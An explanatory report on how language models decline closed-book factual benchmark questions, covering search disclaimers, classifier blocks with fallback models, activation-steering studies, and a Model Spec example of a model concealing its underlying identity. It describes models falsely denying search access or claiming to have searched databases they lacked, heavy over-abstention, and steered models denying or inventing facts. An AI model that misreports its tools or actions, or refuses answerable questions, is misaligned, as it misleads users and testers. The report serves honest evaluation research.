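# Refusals and claims of no search access in factual benchmarks, and instructions to answer from memory

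## What a closed-book question tests and how a model can decline it

A large language model stores what it learns from text in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for the facts a model can recall from its weights alone, because weights are also called parameters. A closed-book question tests this knowledge. The tester asks the model a factual question without giving it a search tool or documents, then compares the response with a known answer. Developers and outside testers run benchmarks of such questions to estimate how much a model knows and how often it makes things up.

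*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), a study of nine models, gives privacy-restricted systems and on-device applications as examples of settings where models must answer from memory. It says a good model in these settings should be highly accurate and should decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge. Most of the trouble with factual benchmarks arises because both requirements affect the same score.

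A closed-book question is also a fair test of recall only if the model had some chance to learn the fact. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Google's Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) therefore accepted only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, on the common assumption that every developer trains on it. They use a separate test in which models must use a search engine.

### Search tools

A model cannot open a web page unless a developer attaches a search tool to the request. *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how the search works. The model decides from the prompt whether to search and writes a query. Anthropic's servers run the query and return the results to the model as text. This can repeat several times before the model writes its final response with citations. In the page's example, a user asks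 when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model sends a four-word query, receives a Wikipedia entry and replies with 30 April 1916.

Attaching the tool does not guarantee a search. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, also says in its documentation that the developer switches the tool on and the model decides whether to use it, typically for information newer than its training data. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for things that are recent, changing or outside its training data, and answers questions about established facts from memory. The birth date of a minor historical figure fits neither description well, because it has been settled for a century or more but the model may never have retained it.

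### The bare interface and the chat product

Programmers can use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and receive text back. Most other people use the same model through a chat product such as claude.ai or ChatGPT. In these products, the company usually puts a system prompt before the conversation, containing instructions and background information that the user does not normally see. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, partly to provide current information and partly to encourage certain behaviour, and that updates to it do not apply to the API.

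How a model should decline a question depends on whether web search can be turned on. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt for one chat model as of 9 November 2026, gives the model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which it cannot answer reliably) as the end of May 2026. Whenever the model is not certain that something it recalls is true, the prompt instructs it to say so and suggest turning on web search. That is sensible advice in an app with a search switch in its settings, but it doesn't help when a benchmark program calls the API, because the program has no such switch.

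Nobody outside Anthropic can fully reproduce the chat product either. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that the app adds unpublished blocks about web search and other tools to the core prompt, depending on what the user has enabled. His evidence is the model's own account of its prompt, which would be weak by itself, but Anthropic confirms that chats with search turned on use unpublished versions. Testers mostly avoid the problem by using the API. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, uses an empty system prompt for all models. If the tester also adds no instruction to the question, the model receives only the question. The software and prompts that a tester uses to put questions to the model are called the harness.

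### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

The best-known set of closed-book questions is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer. OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write them because older sets such as TriviaQA had become too easy. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the writers looked at responses from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one of the four was wrong. For most of the project, all four were versions of GPT-4. A question that all four models declined would not have qualified. The set therefore leans towards questions that models, or at least GPT-4, answer incorrectly, and a cautious model has good reason to decline many of them.

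To keep the answer key stable, a second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed in only if the two agreed. The answer also had to be available by 31 December 2023 and could not be one that changes over time. After a third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

SimpleQA also introduced the three grades that most later work has kept: correct, incorrect and not attempted. A second language model, the grader, compares the response with the reference answer and assigns the grade. "Not attempted" covers a response that neither gives the answer nor contradicts it. One of the examples in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) is a response that tells the user to browse the internet for the answer, so the designers had seen this behaviour before they released the benchmark.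 They ran their own tests without browsing.

A year later Google's Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions. They first allowed only one question per source document, which left 3,095, and then removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664. The original had contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed another 809 questions because the publishers of the source websites had restricted AI developers' use of their pages. They then rebalanced the topics and answer types, which left 1,218 questions, and removed those on which sources conflicted, which left 1,073. For numerical answers, they added an acceptable range to the key. Cleaning a benchmark tends to make it easier, so at several steps they favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, and at the end they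 dropped 73 that leading models could all answer. Dates made up 32.8% of the original answers. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on the group's own runs of the benchmark, gives their share of the new set as 22%. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores when models have tools, and they recommend the benchmark only for testing parametric knowledge.

### One question and the responses to it

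One of the 1,000 questions is "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?" The answer is 24 June 1896. The table gives seven kinds of response a model might produce. The wordings are invented, but several closely resemble wordings in the grading instructions of Haas and colleagues.

| Kind of response | Possible wording | Commits to a date? |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "24 June 1896." | Yes |
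| Wrong answer | "He was born on 3 March 1898." | Yes |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know his exact date of birth." | No |
| Search disclaimer | "I can't browse the web, so I can't look this up." | No |
| Training-cutoff disclaimer | "This may be missing because my training data ends in May 2026." | No |
| Request for context | "Could you tell me which Racim you mean?" | No |
| Hedge with several candidates | "Either 24 June 1896 or 24 June 1898, I'm not sure which." | No |

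The five responses that don't commit to a date are all non-answers, meaning responses without a committed answer, whatever reason the model gives. An abstention is a non-answer given because the model does not know or is not sure. "I don't know" is a clear example. With the others, a tester has to work out whether that was the reason, and often can't tell from the wording alone.

A search disclaimer is a statement, true or false, that the model cannot search, browse or look something up. Even a true disclaimer does not explain the missing date, since many people and some models can give a birth date without looking it up. A response can also contain both a disclaimer and an answer. For example, a model may write that it cannot check but believes the date is 24 June 1896, which is a correct attempt. Counting non-answers by searching the responses for words like "browse" will therefore give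 too high a number.

The cutoff disclaimer is out of place on this question because Racim was born in 1896 and died in 1975, and every question in the set had an answer by the end of 2023. A training cutoff can explain why a model has not heard of last month's election, but a model that cites its cutoff here may well not know the date for some other reason.

The model has little reason to ask for context, because the question gives the artist's first name, nationality and profession, and SimpleQA's question writers had to rule out second readings. Mohammed's older brother Omar, born in 1884, was also an artist, but he is more likely to be the source of a wrong answer than of real confusion about the question. The hedged response is harder to grade because it includes the right date without choosing it, and graders have not all treated such responses the same way.

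A model can also decline by denying the premise, for example by replying that no Algerian artist of that name existed. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that compares models with and without retrieved documents, found that such denials made up 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions when the models had no documents and 13.8% when they had one round of retrieved documents. The mix of abstention and denial also differed between model families. These rates should not be applied to SimpleQA, because the questions were unanswerable by design. When a question has a real answer, a denial is worse for the user than "I don't know" because the denial is false.

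### Safety refusals

These ways of declining differ from a safety refusal, in which a model declines because it judges the request harmful. Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 to decline only where helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". Giving the birth date of a long-dead painter creates no such risk, and neither does answering the other published sample questions from the two benchmarks.

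Writers use "refusal" both for things a model is unable to do and for things it ought not to do. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates the two. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also splits the "should not" group, separating models citing their provider's rules from models citing ethics. The two-way division is enough for a factual benchmark.

Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals are less distinct inside the models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the internal representations of the two in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It found a shared commitment to decline, which then takes a form specific to the type of refusal. The experiments covered single exchanges under controlled training, so it is not known whether the same structure holds in ordinary use.

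A tester also can't simply rely on the label a model gives its own response. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had nine open-weight models label each response to questions on general trivia, common sense, science and medicine as an answer, a "don't know" or a policy refusal. Eight of the models used the policy label never or almost never. The ninth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, put it on 67% of its responses. This very small model seems far more likely to have misused the label than to have refused that many questions on policy grounds.

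### Equal knowledge, unequal scores

Suppose two models would each get 400 of 1,000 questions right if they answered every one. Model A answers them all. Model B declines the 500 questions where its confidence is lowest, 100 of which it would have got right. Accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by all questions, is then 40% for A and 30% for B. If the tester divides by attempted questions instead, A scores 40% and B scores 60%. The ranking therefore depends on the denominator, even though the models would score the same if both answered every question.

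B's restraint is arguably valuable. Wei and colleagues define ideal behaviour as answering as many questions correctly as possible while not attempting those on which the model is not confident, and a user who cannot check the answers would probably prefer B. That is a good reason to measure restraint, but not to include it in a score that readers will take as a measure of knowledge. Meng and colleagues make the related point that a test with a single prompt mixes a model's stored knowledge with how it follows instructions.

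Declining questions can lower a model's score substantially. When Wei and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, Claude answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, but Claude also declined 35% and GPT-4o only 1%. Those figures don't show how much of the gap was due to knowledge. Decline rates vary even more among newer models. On the bare questions of SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI found that Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82%, so Haiku could not score above 18%, however many of the answers are in its weights.

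## Finding out why a model declined

Claude Haiku 4.5's decline rate of 82% has several possible explanations. The simplest is that most of the facts are not in its weights, in which case declining is right and a different prompt would mostly produce wrong guesses. Another is that the weights hold many of the facts, but training has made the model too cautious to state them. A model also declines some questions because the subject looks too recent, even if the answer has not changed for years. Sometimes a safety classifier (a separate program that screens prompts) blocks the question or sends it to a weaker model, so the original model never receives it.

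A model might write "I don't have reliable information about this artist" because it lacks the fact or because it is overcautious. A tester needs to know which before changing the prompt or attributing a low score to lack of knowledge.

### Classifier blocks and fallback models

Classifier blocks are the easiest cause to check, because they usually leave a record outside the text of the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes outside organisations' tests of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's classifiers checked every prompt and flagged those that seemed to concern biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or building AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, including the coding tool Claude Code, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answered the flagged prompts. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate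 log entry, so a tester who saved only the answers would have attributed Opus's answers to Fable. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the tester had set such prompts to be retried on Opus.

The testing organisation Vals AI published scores for Fable 5 both with refused questions retried on Opus and with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% with retries and 55.56% without them, and its rank fell from second to 94th. The gap of almost 38 percentage points comes from questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share of the set. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, which shows that an average over many subjects can hide a high block rate in one of them.

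Artificial Analysis found that Opus had taken over from Fable on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, and it included those answers in the score. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus had taken over. Some of that difference may come from the tasks themselves, since the classifiers flagged tasks on particular subjects.

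A factual benchmark may contain questions about toxins or viruses, which could trigger a classifier. For each response, the tester should save the name of the model that produced it and any notice of a block. Blocks should be counted separately from abstentions because a block gives no evidence about what the model knows. Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, so the block rate may change between runs.

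### A default "can't answer" response

If the intended model did produce the non-answer, the cause lies in the model or the prompt. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the most concrete account of how a model declines a factual question. It breaks Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity down into features, which are patterns of activity that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept, and traces how some features strengthen or weaken others.

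They found that the model declines by default. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is already active and pushes the model towards replying that it has too little information. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers also become active. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. If the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines.

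The researchers then tested this account by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Claude replied quite consistently that he plays chess. The features therefore affect the response. The account is still incomplete. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and the researchers had to change the features by much more than they vary naturally. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

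Recognising a name suppresses the default, and this can happen even when the model lacks the fact needed to answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about a less famous researcher. On a benchmark, this mechanism would lead to wrong answers about obscure details of famous people. Because of it, a model could also decline to give an obscure person's birth date that it has stored, although the experiments did not show this.

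### Steering models towards and away from abstention

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, tested whether they could make three open-weight models abstain more or less often: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers took the average activations for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes is called steering.

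They computed one direction from questions whose accompanying passage lacks the answer, a second from maths problems with no solution, and a third from questions with false premises. They then extracted the component that the three had most in common, which accounted for 55–67% of the total, depending on the model. For each model and dataset, they took 100 answerable questions that the model had answered without steering. Steering along the shared direction made the models abstain on 78–100% of these questions, compared with at most 13% for a random direction of the same strength.

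The direction also worked on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions not used to compute it. When steered, the models abstained on 88–93% of the questions they had previously answered. One published example asks who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but the steered Llama replied that there was no record of any such person. Steering does not change the weights, so a model can deny having information still stored in them.

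On unanswerable questions where the models had always abstained, steering the opposite way lowered the abstention rate to between 2% and 41%. Steering in random directions also lowered it, to between 56% and 84%, so part of the drop comes from any disturbance to the model.

Lim and colleagues did not check whether the original answers were correct, and their abstention rates include responses that also committed to an answer. Counting only non-answers would make the effect much smaller for Qwen. On the three datasets used to find the direction, only 28% of its steered responses withheld an answer altogether, while another 60% mixed an abstention with an answer, mostly by rejecting the question's premise.

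### Whether abstention and safety refusal come apart

The same experiment compared abstention with safety refusal. Lim and colleagues computed a second direction from harmful and harmless requests, then steered the models along it while asking them ordinary trivia questions. Between 96% and 100% of the valid responses used safety language. Under the abstention direction, 87–96% mentioned missing information, uncertainty or false premises. Gemma called the Cleopatra question sexually suggestive under the safety direction and a trick question under the abstention direction.

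Researchers use cosine similarity to measure how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Three other studies from 2026 made similar comparisons. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used questions about fictional people and works. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used maths and code problems that have no valid answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used requests about fictional or unsupported subjects, each paired with a sensitive request in nearly the same words.

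| Study | Models | Questions that call for abstention | Cosine with the safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* | Six, 7–9 billion parameters | Fictional or unsupported subjects | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Three, 8–12 billion | Missing evidence, unsolvable maths, false premises | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Fictional people and works | 0.19 |
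| Du and Hu | Eleven, 1.7–70 billion | Impossible maths and code | 0.02 to 0.13 |

Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions and methods. The highest values come from prompts that were nearly identical apart from the reason for declining. Du and Hu, who report the lowest, first removed the variation that answerable prompts have in common, such as topic and format. Without that step, their average was 0.24 instead of 0.087. All four studies found that the two directions overlap at least a little but are not the same.

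Because of this overlap, changing one behavior can change the other. When Lim and colleagues steered models away from abstention, the models also answered harmful requests that they would otherwise have declined. Itai and colleagues instead subtracted the safety direction from Qwen3-4B's activations. Before the change, the model replied that it was uncertain when asked who played a fictional character in a film. Afterward, it invented an actress. A developer who changes a model's safety training may therefore also change how often it declines factual questions, even if its knowledge stays the same.

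### How training changes abstention

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, and at that stage it always has to guess. Developers teach it to decline later, through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A common method is to ask the model many questions with known answers, then train it to give the correct answer where it was right and to say "I don't know" where it was wrong. Developers also have to decide how to label questions that the model gets right only some of the time. Labeling all of those "I don't know" makes the model more cautious without changing its knowledge.

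The order of training matters too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* trained three models both to decline questions they couldn't answer and to decline harmful requests. Models lost a good deal of general ability and factual accuracy if they learned safety refusal first, but kept both if they first learned to admit ignorance.

Training can also make a model more likely to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with no known answer, false premises, missing details or outdated answers. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and larger Llama models scored almost no higher than smaller ones.

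The best-known result concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and lower even on maths and science, where the training had improved accuracy. Their chains of thought often expressed uncertainty, but their final answers were still definite. Two pairs are a small basis for a general claim, and the results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

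Another of their experiments points to the likely cause. It tested copies of Tülu 3, an open model, that the developers had released after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example responses and from people's preferences between responses, but it got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this clear-cut reward affects how the model handles questions with no checkable answer.

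*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) confirms the finding and shows that developers can reverse it. The study compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions again did worse at abstaining relative to answering, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. They typically identified the gap within the first quarter of the chain of thought and then carried on. Training four models with a reward for stopping once they had settled whether information was missing raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average and made the chains 44% shorter.

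Li and Gu (2026) needed far less training in *AbstentionOPSD*. Qwen3-4B abstained on 47.0% of their unanswerable questions. A two-sentence prompt telling it to answer if it could and otherwise abstain raised this to 74.8%. Ten training steps on a single problem, about a payphone call with no starting rate, raised it to 86.1% without the prompt, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 90.6% to 87.1%. If one example can change so much, the original model's failure to abstain probably reflects a tendency to commit to an answer more than an inability to notice missing information.

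This evidence doesn't predict how a reasoning model will behave on SimpleQA. Most of the questions in these studies lack a necessary detail, which a model can discover by reading closely. A question about Mohammed Racim's birth date is complete, so the model has to judge whether it remembers the date correctly. Testers should still record whether reasoning was on and at what setting, since either may well change the attempt rate.

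AbstentionBench also has the closest available evidence on questions that look too recent. One of its datasets, FreshQA, contains questions whose answers changed after the models' training cutoffs. Models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to abstain less on those whose answers had changed, so the more capable models were, if anything, not cautious enough. The benchmark does not classify the reasons models give for abstaining, so it can't show how often a model cites its cutoff when the answer has long been settled.

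### Changing one thing at a time

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which outside testers of commercial models don't have, but they can apply the same logic to prompts. Itai and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differ in a single slot, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about a novel that does not exist. If the model abstains on one question more often than the other, the difference probably comes from that slot. They used 128 pairs for each cause and ran every question three times.

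A benchmark tester can start with a sample of questions that the model declined. The tester first turns off any fallback model, checks the records for classifier blocks and sets the blocked questions aside. Running the remaining questions several times without changes then gives a baseline, which is needed because model output is partly random and some non-answers will turn into answers by chance. The tester then makes one of the changes below, measures the decline rate, and undoes the change before making another.

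| What to change | Example | If most non-answers disappear | If they remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fame | Replace Mohammed Racim with Pablo Picasso | Declining depends on how familiar the subject is | The model is cautious about this whole type of question, or something in the prompt is stopping it |
| Date | Add "as of 31 December 2023" to a question about a total or a record | The question looked too recent | Recency is not the main cause, even if the response cites the cutoff |
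| Tool state | Add a sentence saying that no search tool is available | The model was treating search as an option | A search disclaimer, if there was one, did not explain the non-answer |
| System prompt | Remove a line that urges caution or, if the prompt is empty, ask for a best guess | Caution was holding back an answer, which may be right or wrong | The fact is probably missing, or the caution is too strong for one sentence to overcome |

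In the fame test, a model that gives Picasso's birth date but declines to give Racim's may not have Racim's date in its weights, or it may have declined by default because the name is unfamiliar. Asking for a best guess helps to distinguish these explanations. If the weights hold only the year of birth, a guess at the exact day has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even a few correct full dates in a small sample are good evidence that the weights hold some of the facts. Wrong dates are weaker evidence that a fact is missing, because a differently worded prompt might still elicit it.

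Invented artists are a useful control. If asking for a best guess also produces confident birth dates for them, the extra answers about real artists are probably guesses too, unless they turn out to be correct.

For the tool test, the added sentence should describe the model's tools without telling it to answer. A tester who adds both "No search tool is available" and "answer from memory" can't tell which one worked, because the second is also an instruction to answer. Switching on a real search tool would not help either, because a correct answer could then come from the web. None of the four steering studies varied the tools, so this test relies on the logic of its design and has less evidence behind it than the fame test. The test does not check whether a model's statement about its search access is true.

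Changing one thing at a time can miss overlapping causes. If a model was trained to be cautious and its system prompt also tells it to be cautious, it may still decline after the tester removes that instruction, and it may also decline when asked for a best guess with the instruction in place. If neither change has an effect alone, the tester should try both together before concluding that the model doesn't know the fact.

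## Checking whether a claim about search access is true

When a model declines a question by writing "I can't browse the web", it makes a factual claim about its setup. To check this claim, a tester needs to know what the model wrote about searching and whether the request included a search tool. The grade doesn't show whether the claim is true, because graders should mark the response as not attempted either way.

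| | The model says it can't search | The model says it has searched |
|---|---|---|
| No search tool | True disclaimer | False claim to have searched |
| Search tool attached | False denial | True if the log contains a search, otherwise false |

The last cell depends on the log because a model with a search tool can report a search that it never ran.

### The four cases

If a tester sends the question about Mohammed Racim's birth date through the API with no tools, and the model replies that it can't look the date up, the disclaimer is true, as expected in a closed-book benchmark. The tester only has to find out why the model didn't answer from memory.

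A false denial is a claim of no search access from a model that does have a search tool. In a chat product, it leaves the user to look up something the model could have found. In a closed-book benchmark, it means the harness wrongly gave the model a search tool, so other answers in the same run may have come from the web.

If a model truthfully says it searched, the run was also not closed-book. Models with tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so searching for even a modest share of the answers would noticeably raise a model's score.

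Haas and colleagues published a model's response that looks like a false claim to have searched. When asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988 (the answer is Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo), the model replied that it was "unable to find" such a player "in the major soccer databases I have access to". It suggested that he might have played at a level with little documentation online, and asked for his teams or position to help narrow down the search. Haas and colleagues don't name the model or say whether it had tools, but they ran their reported evaluations without any. If they ran this model the same way, it had no databases to search.

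A reply like this is more misleading than "I don't know", because the reader would conclude that the databases have no entry for the player, when the model has only failed to recall his name. Haas and colleagues report that claims of missing or hard-to-find information were among the recurring patterns that confused the original SimpleQA grader, but they don't say how often these claims occur.

Some statements are too vague to check. "I couldn't find any information about this artist" may only mean that the model recalled nothing, and "I don't have access to that information" could refer to its memory or its tools. It is safer to call a claim false only if it mentions something specific, such as a search, a website or a database, and to count the vague ones separately.

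A false claim about search access is not necessarily a lie. Some of OpenAI's models reason in a hidden chain of thought that developers see only in summary, if at all. An outside tester can therefore show that a claim was wrong, but usually can't tell whether the model's reasoning took its available tools into account.

### How a model learns which tools it has

A model can't inspect the program that runs it. It has to infer which tools it has from the text it receives and from patterns it learned in training, and both can mislead it.

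The most direct way to check a claim about search access is to read the list of tool definitions. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public guidelines for model behavior, a system or developer message lists the available tools, with a description of each and the syntax for using it.

A prompt that contains only a question has no tool list and usually no statement that tools are unavailable, so the model has to infer from the missing list that it has no tools.

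A list of tools can also be incomplete, because products with many tools may leave some definitions out of the prompt and give the model a tool for finding the rest. Anthropic's developer page *Tool search* describes a catalogue of up to 10,000 tools. The search compares the model's query with the tools' names and descriptions and returns at most five tools by default. A tool named "search_slack_messages" comes up for more kinds of request than one named "query_slack". If a developer gives a web search tool a poor name and description, the model may fail to find it and then wrongly report that it can't search.

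Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, quotes a rule from Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for the Claude apps. Claude must run the tool search before concluding that it lacks access to files, past conversations or any other external data. Under this rule, "I don't have access to X" is correct only if the search finds no matching tool. The rule suggests that Anthropic had seen false denials or expected them, but it doesn't show how common they were. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) is a later version of the prompt, dated 9 November.

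System prompts can be confusing about what a model can access. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the prompt that Anthropic published on 1 September for chats with web search turned off. In one paragraph, Anthropic tells Claude that it can search a documentation page about Claude Tag, a product for the workplace chat service Slack, and neighbouring pages. In the next, Anthropic tells Claude that it has no documentation access. A model that relied on the first paragraph could offer a search it cannot run.

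Other instructions don't specify whether Claude can search. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the Claude Opus 5 prompt about a temporary suspension of two Anthropic models. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to check for newer information "when it can search" and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's website. Anthropic can use this wording in chats with or without search, but Claude must work out from the rest of its prompt whether it can search.

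Testers can cause the same confusion. If someone pastes the Fable 5.1 prompt into an API request to imitate the app, the request includes the statement that users can turn on web search in their settings. If the model then recommends doing so, it is repeating that statement. OpenAI says it may insert system messages that developers don't know about, so its models may receive more than the question even when the tester leaves the system prompt empty.

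There is less direct evidence about habits learned in training. A model may have learned from many conversations in which an assistant reports on a search or apologises for being unable to browse, and it could repeat either in the wrong setting. The reply about Juan Guzmán reads like a report from an assistant that had access to databases, though Haas and colleagues did not trace the source of the wording.

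A model's information about its own tools, like its knowledge of current events, can go out of date. This can happen if a developer adds search to a product after training the model. Willison notes a similar problem with current events: the Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was president because the model would otherwise rely on older information and deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has a later knowledge cutoff.

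### Developers' rules on describing tools

OpenAI asks its models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". A model breaks this rule if it falsely denies having search access, which is a capability, or falsely claims to have searched, which is an action.

However, a developer can override this default with an explicit instruction, though a hint that the developer would prefer secrecy is not enough. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to call itself Fred and to conceal that it is based on GPT-4. When a user asks directly whether it is, OpenAI counts "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as a compliant answer. By the same logic, a company could tell a model to conceal its search tool, and the model's denial would comply with the *Model Spec*, but OpenAI warns that misleading people in this way may violate its usage policies. A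 tester who finds a false denial in another company's product therefore needs to see the system prompt to tell whether the model broke the rule or followed the developer's instruction.

These passages come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document partly as a target and does not claim that the company's models already meet it perfectly. The rules help decide whether a response counts as a fault, but they don't show how often the fault occurs.

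Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5.1 has no equally general rule about tools, but it does cover cases where Claude can't check something. Claude should say so when it states a name or figure it can't verify, and say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for an answer. For current events, it should give its latest information, warn that this may be out of date and point the user to web search. It should mention its cutoff, the end of June 2026, only when relevant.

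Under these instructions, Claude shouldn't cite its cutoff when someone asks for Racim's birth date, though it may still suggest turning on web search, as Opus 5 may. The app's prompt doesn't apply to the API, so it can't explain the same suggestion when a tester sees it there.

### Whether models search when they need to

A false denial does the most damage when the model can't answer from memory. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested whether GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 would use an available search tool in that situation. Kale ran both models through their APIs, allowed each up to two searches per question, and did not mention the tool in the prompt.

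Kale used two sets of questions. The static set has 783 questions that Kale selected from an existing test set, TempRAGEval. They ask about fixed facts from before May 2024, such as who was president of India's Constituent Assembly between June 1947 and December 1948. Kale asked these once with the search tool and once without it. The dynamic set has 288 questions that Kale adapted from static ones to ask about the present, such as who South Sudan's finance minister is. Their answers changed after February 2025, the later of the two models' knowledge cutoffs, so neither model could have learned the current answers in training and both had to search. Kale checked that the right answers appeared in the first one or two Google results, and ran the experiments over two days in November 2025 so that the answers would not change partway through.

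| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Static accuracy without the search tool | 52.3% | 41.4% |
| Static accuracy with the search tool | 84.6% | 74.7% |
| Dynamic questions on which the model searched | 252 of 288 (87.5%) | 262 of 288 (91.0%) |
| Dynamic accuracy with the search tool | 68.4% | 60.8% |

GPT-5-mini failed to search on 36 questions that required it, and Claude on 26. Neither model got any of those right. Kale doesn't report what the models wrote on those questions. They may have named a former minister, which is a mistake but not a false denial, or they may have said they couldn't search. If false denials occurred only when a model hadn't searched, their rate was at most 12.5% for GPT-5-mini and 9% for Claude, and could have been zero.

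The wording of the questions may explain some of the missed searches. Kale intended words such as "currently" to signal that the answer was recent, but one published question is about who was Rwanda's environment minister before Bernadette Arakwiye. It has no such signal, so the model would have to detect that its training didn't cover Arakwiye's time as minister.

A search didn't guarantee a correct answer either. Since the models got every unsearched dynamic question wrong, their accuracy when they searched works out at about 78% for GPT-5-mini and 67% for Claude. Claude searched on 607 of the 783 static questions. After searching, it corrected 246 of its earlier wrong answers, replaced 26 correct answers with wrong ones, and left another 117 wrong. A true claim to have searched therefore came with a wrong answer almost a quarter of the time. Kale's equivalent counts for GPT-5-mini are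 inconsistent with the model's overall accuracy.

The improvement on the static questions may not be due to search alone, because Kale also changed the prompt. Kale instructed the models without search to answer from their knowledge and not to fabricate, but left out the warning against fabrication when they had search. This warning can make a model decline more often, and Kale's exact-match grading counted non-answers as wrong. The prompt without search also described the model as an expert at answering "based on provided context", although it included only the question. Such wording encourages false statements about missing documents. The grading instructions of Haas and colleagues include an example response of this kind, which states that "the provided text" doesn't mention Barack Obama's children.

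Kale also asked the models how confident they were and concluded that search made them overconfident. With search, expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Claude. But a model that is right 84.6% of the time can be overconfident by at most 15.4 percentage points on average, so overconfidence alone can't explain GPT-5-mini's 0.27. The models may have become more overconfident on some answers and more underconfident on others.

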